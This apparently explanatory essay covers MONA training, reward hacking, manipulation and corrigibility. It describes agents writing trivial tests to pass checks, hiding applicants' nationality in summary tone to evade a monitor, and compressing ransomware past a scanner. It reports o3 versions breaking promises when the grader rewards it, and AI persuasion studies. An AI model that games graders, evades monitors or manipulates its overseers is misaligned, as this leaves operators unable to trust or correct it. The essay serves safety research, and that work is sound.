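The training is "myopic" because it optimizes only for the current step, but the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead when judging that step. The approval can come from a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the step.

The change to the training software is small. The agent works through the whole task as usual. The trainers then split the record into one-step episodes, add each step's approval score to its reward, and run the ordinary update.

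Suppose the AI in the carbon-capture project reports on its design in the first month, and in the second month asks for money to build the plant. The rating below is the operators' whole judgement of the first report, including how useful they expect it to be later. All the figures are invented.

| First report | Operators' rating | Expected reward in month two | Total used by ordinary training | Total used by MONA |
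| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Flattering, and rated lower because it is vague | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Flattering, and rated higher because it is pleasant | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours both flattering reports over the plain one because they make the operators more receptive in the second month. MONA doesn't reward that later effect, so it favours the plain report over the vague one. But it favours the pleasant report over both because its flattery raises the rating immediately.

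### Which pathways it closes

The researchers proved the general version of this with the graphical test for instrumental control incentives. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing a step has an incentive to control every later state of the world and every later reward, whereas under MONA it has an incentive to control only the step's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. Later rewards still exist, but training does not maximise them for this step. The graph in the proof describes the training set-up, so nobody has to find one inside the model.

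MONA works rather like a whitelist. It blocks every path, good or bad, from a step to later rewards, and the overseer's approval restores only the paths that the overseer can foresee and likes. A path-specific objective blocks paths more selectively, but designers must first specify the delicate variable.

MONA also helps prevent tricks that nobody thought to forbid. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an agent learns to earn money by sending ransomware, and a scanner checks its outgoing code. If the developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner finds something, ordinary training may teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, even if the overseer never considered that trick, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer sees some reason to approve of it.

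The proof is about incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent can set up a hack by accident if a step that looks good for other reasons makes the hack possible. Habits from earlier training may also lead a model to hack without any reward for doing so.

### The three tests

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings they had designed to encourage multi-step hacks. In the two language-model tests, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

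In the first experiment, the agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the test cases for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on the share of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer.

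After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward during training, but the MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

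In the second test, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

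The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored well above that and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary included a description of her debt-to-income ratio as very low, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities this way greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores and hardly affected the MONA agents'.

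The monitor did not cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and so found the indirect method first.

The third test was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, and the designers want exactly one box in the hole. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in. The approval came from the calculated value of each move for an agent that behaves as intended.

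The agent did not learn to block the camera with a horizon of one step, but blocking became more common as the researchers lengthened the horizon towards ordinary training. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task, but with some longer horizon, the agent still performed well without hacking. MONA also corrected an agent that began by cheating every time, and this took about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

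A fourth test, an auction, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried secret signals, but under both training methods they ended up bidding honestly up to their limits.

The experiments show convincingly that removing later rewards can prevent a multi-step hack that ordinary training would teach. They are weaker evidence about long projects, because the language-model tests had only two steps and the grid is a toy environment.

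### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

Whether this training works depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. In a variation of the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the result as the approval. This made the approval depend on real outcomes. The agent was still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to write nationality into the tone, because the tone affected the frozen copy's decisions.

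The paper ranks ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any step they couldn't follow up. The researchers usually prefer a looser version, in which overseers predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, whose traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why. The method that depends most on outcomes is to run the whole task and base approval on how it went, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

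In the carbon-capture project, operators using MONA should therefore judge the first report before they know whether it helped to win funding. Judging this early excludes some useful evidence, because after a month they would also know which reports had been accurate.

### Follow-up work

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the same grid to study what happens when the overseer is a learned model instead of an exact calculation. The baseline came from data the original team had released for a neural-network version of the test. By the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA.

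Heath's overseer learned from examples to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour or to a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

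Another group partly repeated the loan test with a less capable model in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026). (Steganography means hiding a message inside innocent-looking content.) The model did not learn to encode nationality on its own, so the researchers first rewarded it over 1,000 training steps for writing warmly about Welsh applicants and coldly about English ones. This suggests that weaker models may avoid some hacks only because they never try them. If so, a safe result from ordinary training on a weak model would be weak evidence that a stronger one is safe.

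Neither project tests MONA on a capable model doing a long task, which is where the method is supposed to matter.

### What short-sighted training costs

A MONA agent learns to plan only as far ahead as its overseer can foresee. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have rated it low, so MONA would probably never have taught it. AlphaGo could learn such moves safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Operators who want a good capture material have no exact definition of success, and a step that baffles them might be a brilliant idea or a hack.

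The agent can still do better than its overseer. The researchers proved that if the approval for each possible step equals the value an expert would go on to achieve after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can consider many steps and choose the best one instead of the expert's usual one. They also proved that if the approval reflects perfect play, the agent plays perfectly. But both proofs assume exact approval, and Heath's 11.9% result shows how far performance can fall with a crude substitute, at least after short training.

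The size of a step is another compromise. MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits inside one step. Its own programming experiment allowed one, since the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Steps therefore have to be small enough for an overseer to judge. If the AI delivers a complete factory design in one step, the overseer has the same problem as operators who must decide whether to veto a plan they can't follow. Smaller steps are easier to check, but they require many more judgements, and the agent can learn even less from how they fit together.

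These drawbacks make MONA unattractive to developers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, describes the field's central technical problem as working out which earlier steps contributed to a final reward. Solving it would make ordinary training better at teaching long strategies, including those MONA is designed not to teach.

The Google DeepMind team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That judgement looks weaker now, because *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, September 2026) reports that modern agents often cheat, sometimes by exploiting the tests that check their work and sometimes against explicit instructions. MONA would not remove all of this cheating, since some of it could happen in a single step.

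### The overseer's judgement as a target

Under MONA, a model can still learn to mislead its overseer within a single step, because training rewards any step the overseer rates highly, whether or not it deserves the rating. The MONA paper acknowledges this and recommends combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual steps.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how a tired overseer may accept any explanation that reads fluently. If developers then train the system on those approvals, they reinforce the behaviour that got past the overseer. MONA would remove the reward for wearing an overseer out to get easier approval later, because that takes more than one step, but it would still reward writing fluently to an overseer who is already tired.

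*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that training can make a model attend to its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Normally, a model that tries to please the grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers want, because the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers distinguished between the two by changing what the model believed.

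Researchers took two copies of a model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader rewarded, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

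The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities.

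The clearest result was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

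In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The difference between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when honesty appeared likely to be rewarded, and much less honest when it did not. In one run that the researchers selected as an illustration, the late version wrote in its reasoning that the leadership objects to broken promises, then wrote a plan to make the promise and break it.

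Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for passing coding tests until it learned to alter the tests. On short programming tasks, the original model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

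The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The training also rewarded outcomes, so the study doesn't show that MONA would have the same effect. But MONA still rewards a model according to a grader's judgement, and a model that predicts that judgement accurately will score well under either method. Testing a model the same way before and after MONA training would show whether short-sightedness weakens the tendency.

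One possible answer in Christiano's essay is to apply approval to the agent's internal decisions as well. Arthur would then carry out a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it. Hugh might wrongly rate a flattering report highly, but he would not approve of a search for ways to flatter him, so Arthur would never begin one. Trainers of a language model can't easily do this, because most of its internal computation doesn't come in steps that people can read. They could rate its written reasoning, but the monitor in the loan test read everything the agent wrote and still missed the nationality.

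## Separating honest persuasion from psychological exploits

Operators can't veto every pathway that runs through their own minds, because a report that changes none of their beliefs is useless. They need a rule that separates honest reports from manipulation, including tricks they haven't thought of.

### Defining deception and manipulation

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and colleagues use causal models to propose definitions of deception and intention. An agent deceives someone about a statement if it intentionally causes that person to believe the statement, the statement is false, and the agent doesn't believe it. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if some other action would have served it at least as well had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

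In the carbon-capture example, praise raises the flattering plan's score from 0.48 to 0.76. If the operators were certain to be as willing to approve as praise makes them, a plain report on the same design would also score 0.76. By this test, the AI praised them to win their approval. It may still not have deceived them, since every compliment may be accurate and the operators may approve the plan in a good mood without believing anything false.

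Carroll and colleagues cover such cases in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", the definition can be applied without settling whether a machine really has intentions.

The plain report and the flattering message differ in whether the AI hides how it is trying to influence its operators. Operators know that a cost table is there to inform their decision, but not that a compliment is there to make them skip the arithmetic. Intention alone doesn't separate the two messages, because the AI writes both to win approval and could skip either one if approval were guaranteed.

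*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, which found that telling participants a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. But a sound argument may also lose force when readers distrust its source, so a message that becomes less persuasive after disclosure isn't necessarily an exploit.

### Approving types of channel

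The simplest rule is a whitelist of channels, such as one that allows only written argument. Operators can enforce it without a theory of psychology, since anyone can see whether the AI sent a document or made a phone call. They can add a blacklist of threats, lies and emotional abuse. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, thought it very plausible that an AI could learn from examples to avoid such methods.

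Armstrong doubted that this would achieve much. In his example, an ageing billionaire writing his will asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire has no time to look through them all, so the valet can change the inheritance by putting bad pictures of one grandnephew on top, even though all the photographs are genuine. Armstrong argued that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation, no list of forbidden methods could be complete.

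Choosing which results to report can strongly affect what readers believe, even in a dry technical report. Suppose the AI has run 20 honest tests of its design, and 9 went well and 11 went badly. Each good result doubles the odds that the design works, and each bad one halves them. Starting from even odds, the full set gives odds of 2⁹ to 2¹¹, or a 20% chance. If the report has room for six results and the AI chooses six good ones, readers who take them for a fair sample would put the odds at 64 to 1, or a 98% chance.

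Even if operators demanded all the results, the AI would still choose which tests to run, what to compare the design with and what to put on the first page. Each new rule would push it towards the nearest unblocked strategy.

Armstrong's honest valet asks what the billionaire cares about and brings a representative selection of photographs. But the billionaire might say he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after some coaxing. Which photographs are representative then depends on which of the billionaire's values the valet uses to choose them, and a rule about channels can't determine which values he should use.

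### What persuades people in experiments

Armstrong's irresistible conversation is hypothetical, but researchers have since measured how much chatbots change people's views and which methods work best. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models were instructed to argue for a particular side, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

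GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Restricting these models to one short text would have removed about 30% of their effect. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect in conversation remained a month later.

The most successful instruction told the models to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judgement and exchange personal stories. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. Most of the effect came from the quantity of information, and each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points.

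This looks encouraging for a whitelist of written arguments, because people were responding to apparent evidence and hardly at all to personal weak spots. But the researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that methods that made the models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations averaged nine minutes, which leaves about 20 seconds per claim. A channel restricted to factual argument can therefore still give people more claims than they have time to check. Operators who approve such a channel should probably limit the number of claims and have someone else verify them.

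One of the methods worked like a small-scale planner. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 points for models that commercial developers had already trained heavily, perhaps because their candidate replies were similar. A planner that searches for the message most likely to win approval could compare far more than 12 messages.

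These experiments measured opinions, whereas approving a plan is an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared the two and found no correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour such as signing a petition. The amount people said they had learned predicted changes in attitude (a correlation of 0.85) but not in behaviour (−0.16). In one experiment, the instruction to use information was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at changing behaviour. An AI that searches for ways to get operators to sign an approval form may therefore settle on a method other than giving them information.

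Covert influence has looked much weaker in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue covertly against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

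| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert chatbot lacked opportunities to influence people. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion, 40% of its targets never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

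Operators reviewing a plan have no such protection, because their conversation with the AI is about the plan. A smaller test in the same study is closer to their situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect is modest, but the model was following a fixed instruction and had not searched for what worked best on these people.

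None of the experiments shows an AI nearly as persuasive as Armstrong's, which can convince anyone of anything. But they give little reason to expect AI to be limited to human levels of persuasion, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is already more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

### Replacing people with noise

Beyond checking which channel a plan uses, operators could check whether it works only because the AI predicted how people would react. The noise test from the 2022 thread is meant to detect this by scoring each plan again with people's predicted behaviour scrambled.

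Suppose the conventional and flattering plans each need one approval from the operators and 20 tasks from technicians, who install pumps, calibrate sensors and so on. The nanofactory needs one approval and two tasks. A fourth plan starts the nanofactory without asking anyone and needs no human help at all. In the second scoring, each human action has a 10% chance of turning into a random one, which ruins the plan. (These figures are invented, and the ordinary scores already allow for normal human error.)

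| Plan | Human actions needed | Ordinary score | Score with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 21 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Flattering | 21 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Nanofactory | 3 | 0.665 | 0.48 |
| Nanofactory, started without approval | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The conventional and flattering plans both lose 89% of their score, so no threshold on that loss could separate them. The conventional plan fails mainly because it relies on technicians to do their jobs. Only the plan that ignores the operators completely loses nothing.

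Limiting the noise to the operators' decision would exempt the technicians, but the test still couldn't distinguish honest persuasion from exploitation. Suppose the second scoring replaces that decision with a coin toss. The conventional plan falls from 0.54 to 0.45, a loss of 17%, and the flattering plan falls from 0.76 to 0.40, a loss of 47%. An honest report on a design so good that 95% of operators would approve it also loses 47%. The test measures how confidently the planner expects approval, and operators approve predictably both when a plan is excellent and when a message exploits them.

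A better test might change only the wording of a message. The planner could restate the message's facts plainly and predict the operators' decision again. This would catch the flattering message, much as freezing the operators' mood does in a path-specific objective. Both methods need someone to decide what to hold fixed. But the test would miss the six favourable test results, because they are all facts.

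### Leaving minds out of the AI's model

An AI that can't predict people in detail would find it hard to search for their weaknesses, which is the idea behind the behaviourism principle in Yudkowsky's list. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a genie, meaning an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, that understands materials and machines but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked when it was unfashionable to discuss the inner details of people's minds.

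The restriction would make the AI less able to manipulate its programmers and less likely to simulate people in such detail that the simulations might be conscious. The AI could still do very valuable engineering.

Designers would need a set of safe, simple models of people and a reliable way to notice whenever the AI starts building a better one. The second is harder because it must also cover models of anything that people partly affect. In the carbon-capture project, that includes steel prices, pump delivery dates and the number of technicians who turn up on a Monday. People could approve each subject by hand, but they couldn't keep up if the AI asked to model a new one every second.

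The restriction would also make the AI worse at ordinary work. An AI that knows little about people can't foresee that a tired night shift will confuse two similar valves, or that a report will baffle its readers. An anonymous commenter on the Arbital page argued that developers would be unlikely to accept such a large loss of ability for safety. The commenter also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people probably has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble in another way.

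Manipulation may not need a detailed model of minds. The scoring model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study only predicted a change in belief from the conversation so far, but using it increased the small model's effect by half. A planner with a list of past messages and their approval rates could likewise learn that compliments work, without a model of why they do.

One contributor to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* listed some further consequences of telling an AI not to reason about its users. The users have to do more of the checking themselves, so plans must be easy to read. The AI should also never show them information optimised to persuade, but as noted earlier, it could hardly recognise such information without a model of its readers. Even warning users about a persuasive message could do harm by drawing their attention to it. The contributor preferred to choose tasks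 in which persuasive material is unlikely to arise, such as chemistry rather than political advice.

### Comparing people with their uninfluenced selves

Another approach compares people's minds after the AI acts with what they would have been otherwise. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, based a formal measure of corrigibility on this comparison in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024).

His measure starts with power, meaning how far a person's actions bring about what that person values. Power is the expected value of the outcome when the person acts on their own values, minus the expected value when they act on values drawn at random, with both outcomes scored by the person's real values. In one example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, and her servants bring what she orders. Her expected value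 is 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70. If she acted on randomly drawn values, each food would be equally likely and her expected value would be 13.3, so her power is about 57.

If the servants instead read her face and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders, she eats better but her power is zero. Her power is also zero if someone makes her order pizza regardless of what she values. This is one plausible explanation of what is wrong with the flattering message. To the extent that praise wins approval from any operators, whatever they care about, their decision no longer reflects anything about them.

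Power alone would still permit brainwashing, since an AI could replace people's values and then serve the new ones faithfully. Harms therefore multiplies the gain in power by a measure of similarity:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity(values given the AI's policy, values if the AI does nothing)

Empowerment is the increase in expected power compared with an AI that does nothing. Similarity ranges from 0, when the distributions of values don't overlap, to 1, when they are identical.

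Suppose an AI can empower its operators by 10 units without changing their values. Teaching them some philosophy would raise this to 11 but reduce the similarity between their old and new values to 0.8. The lesson would lower the AI's score from 10 to 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the AI would not teach it, even if the operators would be glad to have learned. Harms pointed out this flaw himself, saying that the measure discourages even a talk about the history of philosophy. He used it because he knew of no better one, and later added a warning that the whole formalism was critically flawed.

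A critic noticed that the measure also stops the AI from protecting people. If a fraudster would have changed the operators' values had the AI never acted, shielding the operators moves their values away from that baseline. Harms replied that the baseline could instead be what happens if the AI freezes for a minute. The baseline values would then be roughly the operators' current ones, and the AI could build them a fortress if they asked.

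In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) thought the problem was worse than Harms had admitted, because even plain facts change what people want. Harms answered that his measure concerns terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. Under that measure, an AI may tell someone that the shop is closed, which changes their plan, but may not tell them harrowing stories about pigs' suffering to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection.

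With that distinction, the AI could send its cost report. But the similarity term would also allow the flattering message, because a compliment that makes people skip the arithmetic doesn't change their terminal values. Only the power term could rule it out. Comparing beliefs as well as terminal values would rule out the report, since the operators would never have heard of the design without the AI.

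A more generous baseline is what people would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. By this standard, an AI counsels people if it moves them towards those conclusions and manipulates them if it moves them away. Byrnes considered this worth exploring but asked whether such reflection has a definite result, and whether people would like it. He also had no idea how to train an AI to pursue something so abstract.

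*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a measurable baseline. In these polls, members of the public study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. The benchmark compares how people's views change after talking to a chatbot with how views changed in earlier polls. No such poll exists for a new capture material, and a change in the same direction as in a poll might still come from a bad argument.

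A proposal from the literature on eliciting latent knowledge, summarised in a comment on Byrnes's essay, replaces the single baseline with many. The AI considers everything it could do and the future people who would result from each action. It acts only if those people, taken together, would approve. All of them can ask an honest AI what happened in the other futures. Someone who saw an irresistible advertisement for paperclips might be delighted with a world full of paperclips, but the larger number of people who never saw it would be appalled.

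In the carbon-capture example, operators who had received a plain report would judge the flattering one. This handles influence that makes its victims grateful well, but the result depends on how much weight each possible future receives. If an experience would make a person care about cats one unit more, and futures that include it receive half the total weight, the compromise makes that person care half a unit more. Someone has to choose the weights, and different weights give different answers.

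### Asking what the AI is trying to achieve

Armstrong had expected definitions based on outcomes to run into this kind of trouble. If the billionaire asks what makes a good charity, the valet can steer him towards low administrative costs, animal welfare or whatever touches his heart, and each would fit his vague ideas. The AI can't tell which advice respects him without working out what he truly values. Armstrong concluded that strong, long-term corrigibility is part of the problem of learning human values, and that an AI which had solved that problem might as well pursue those values directly.

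Christiano replied in a comment that corrigibility need not depend on either methods or outcomes, because people can ask what the AI is trying to do. Suppose an AI holds a pleasant conversation with him in order to make him value something. If he asks why and it answers truthfully, he can say that he doesn't want that kind of influence, and it will stop. If it lies, he can look for inconsistencies, as in the consistency check mentioned earlier. Christiano thought an AI that answers such questions honestly was clearly distinct from one that maintains an elaborate set of lies, even if people rarely checked.

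Armstrong saw this as an improvement on earlier versions but thought true answers could easily mislead. A scheming valet, asked what he was trying to achieve, could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as instructed.

Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, described a failure that involves no scheming. An AI tells its user that moral philosophy probably supports a certain value, and offers to set out the best arguments for and against it. The AI is completely honest, but it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its effort to be clear makes those arguments very convincing. The user can question it for as long as they like, find nothing wrong, and still adopt a mistaken value.

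Wei Dai then asked whether, after that conversation, the AI should follow the user's original values or the new ones. Nothing in the design would return the AI to the original values, but if it follows the new ones, its target changes whenever it persuades the user. Christiano chose the user's current values and accepted that the target would change. He wanted an AI that influences people's values in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He didn't expect this to remove the risk of moral error.

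Wei Dai answered that small mistakes about how people want to be influenced could accumulate, and that many people have only a vague idea of what they want. Christiano agreed that these were open problems separate from corrigibility, but gave them lower priority. He suggested that changes in work, schooling and religion over the last few centuries might have done more than AI will to change people's values in unwelcome ways. Wei Dai expected AI to have a greater effect than other communications technology, because almost all human interaction would eventually pass through AI.

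Christiano's answer may be good enough for a capture material, because the operators know fairly well what they want and can ask why a report opens with a compliment. An advisory AI that talks with people for years about how they should live is much closer to Wei Dai's case, where honest answers about its purpose would give only limited protection.

### Whether people's goals are definite enough

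Byrnes doubts that there is a principled line between honest persuasion and manipulation. He works on the safety of AI whose motivation would resemble the human brain's, and he wanted a definition of manipulation robust enough to build into such a system. He argues that people's long-term goals are partly undecided and change with what they hear. A rule against manipulation therefore has to separate good ways of changing those goals from bad ones without using the goals themselves as the standard.

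He thinks people usually draw the line using an intuition about free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. This treats a person's will as the start of a causal chain. But Ahmed's desires also have causes, such as his upbringing, hunger and conversations. The better an AI can predict the effects of those causes, the less it needs the idea that a decision starts with Ahmed.

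People also reserve the word "manipulation" for influence they dislike. Books that teach readers to sway others, such as *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, call it influence. Byrnes fears that an AI that disliked manipulation but had another strong goal would do the same, gradually shifting people's norms towards that goal while classifying each step as helpful counsel.

Byrnes thinks nobody can explain a difficult new idea without caring whether the listener understands it. He therefore considers the obvious solution, an AI that provides information and doesn't care what people conclude, unworkable. He wants an AI that behaves like "a disagreeable nerd", noticing confusion and looking for a clearer explanation. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that works to change one will also change the other.

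A commenter suggested that the AI try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments without trying to influence their verdict. Operators could test their understanding by answering questions about a plan's cost, failed trials and alternatives before they vote. Operators who received the flattering message would probably do badly, since it works by making people check less. The AI might still teach only the facts that help its case, so someone else would have to set the questions.

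In another reply, a commenter considered whether the result depends on the listener. If an AI wants a world full of pink ponies and is good at manipulation, everyone it talks to will end up wanting pink ponies, including people who hate horses. With honest counsel, nobody can predict the outcome without knowing the person. Suppose a plain report on the nanofactory wins approval from 20% of cautious operators and 90% of bold ones, while tailored messages win over 95% of both. The tailored messages have removed the influence of the operators' caution, much as the servants removed the queen's power by ignoring her orders. The commenter admitted that good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer too. An AI could also leave people a token choice, such as pink ponies or magenta mermaids.

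Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposed asking whether people regard a change in their opinions as legitimate. Many people expect that trying heroin would make them want more, but they avoid it because they don't trust the process that would change their minds. In the same way, they might refuse in advance to talk to a manipulative AI. Demski suggested training a fast AI to predict where a slower process of reflection that people trust would lead them. He expected a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes agreed that the word "legitimacy" was helpful but said it didn't give him the simple definition he needed.

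Others thought a sharp line between persuasion and manipulation was unnecessary. One commenter would tell a corrigible AI not to do anything its users would consider manipulation, and to report anything they might object to. If the AI said it liked pink ponies and planned to keep mentioning how wonderful they are, the users could tell it to stop. A critic replied that an AI with such a preference would also have a reason to keep users from asking about it, or to arrange for someone more sympathetic to ask. The disagreement came down to whether the AI's desire to follow instructions would be stronger than its desire for ponies.

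## Side effects the planner does not rely on

A plan that uses only approved means and is reported honestly can still do serious harm through side effects that don't contribute to its goal. The graphical test for means doesn't detect these side effects, and the planner's score doesn't include them, so operators need other ways to find or limit them.

### What the nanofactory sets off

Suppose the operators change their minds and approve machines that build more machines. The nanofactory plan is then open to the planner again, and it has at least these side effects:

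| Side effect | When it appears | What the operators have still not decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat and toxic waste | While the machines work | How much is acceptable, and where it may go |
| Leftover machines that can make other things | After the last batch of material | Whether the machines stop, and what anyone may reprogram them to make |
| Power for whoever controls the machines | As soon as the first ones work | Who may use, copy or sell them |
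| Knowledge of the design | When someone outside the project learns it | Whether others may build a factory with fewer precautions |
| Lost orders for rival suppliers | When the material sells | Very little, since any good material would have this effect |

The operators approved a chain that runs from the first machine to the finished material, and the waste is not part of that chain. Treating the waste may even lower the plan's score slightly, for example from 0.665 to 0.65, because the treatment equipment can break down. A planner that chooses plans only by score would then leave the equipment out. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier warning that an agent indifferent to part of its environment may cause major disruption there for "even a tiny advantage".

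Changes in control are harder to list than waste because they can happen without physical damage. Even an idle nanofactory changes what its owner could do. The operators asked for a capture material and now have to decide who may own a general manufacturing technology, and their neighbours and government also have a stake in that decision.

A comment by Thane Ruthenis on the forum essay *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* comes closer than anyone in the 2022 thread to fully describing how operators would review a plan's side effects. In Ruthenis's proposal, the AI must report all of a plan's predictable effects, not only its means, so that its operators can veto a nanofactory that would boil the oceans as a by-product.

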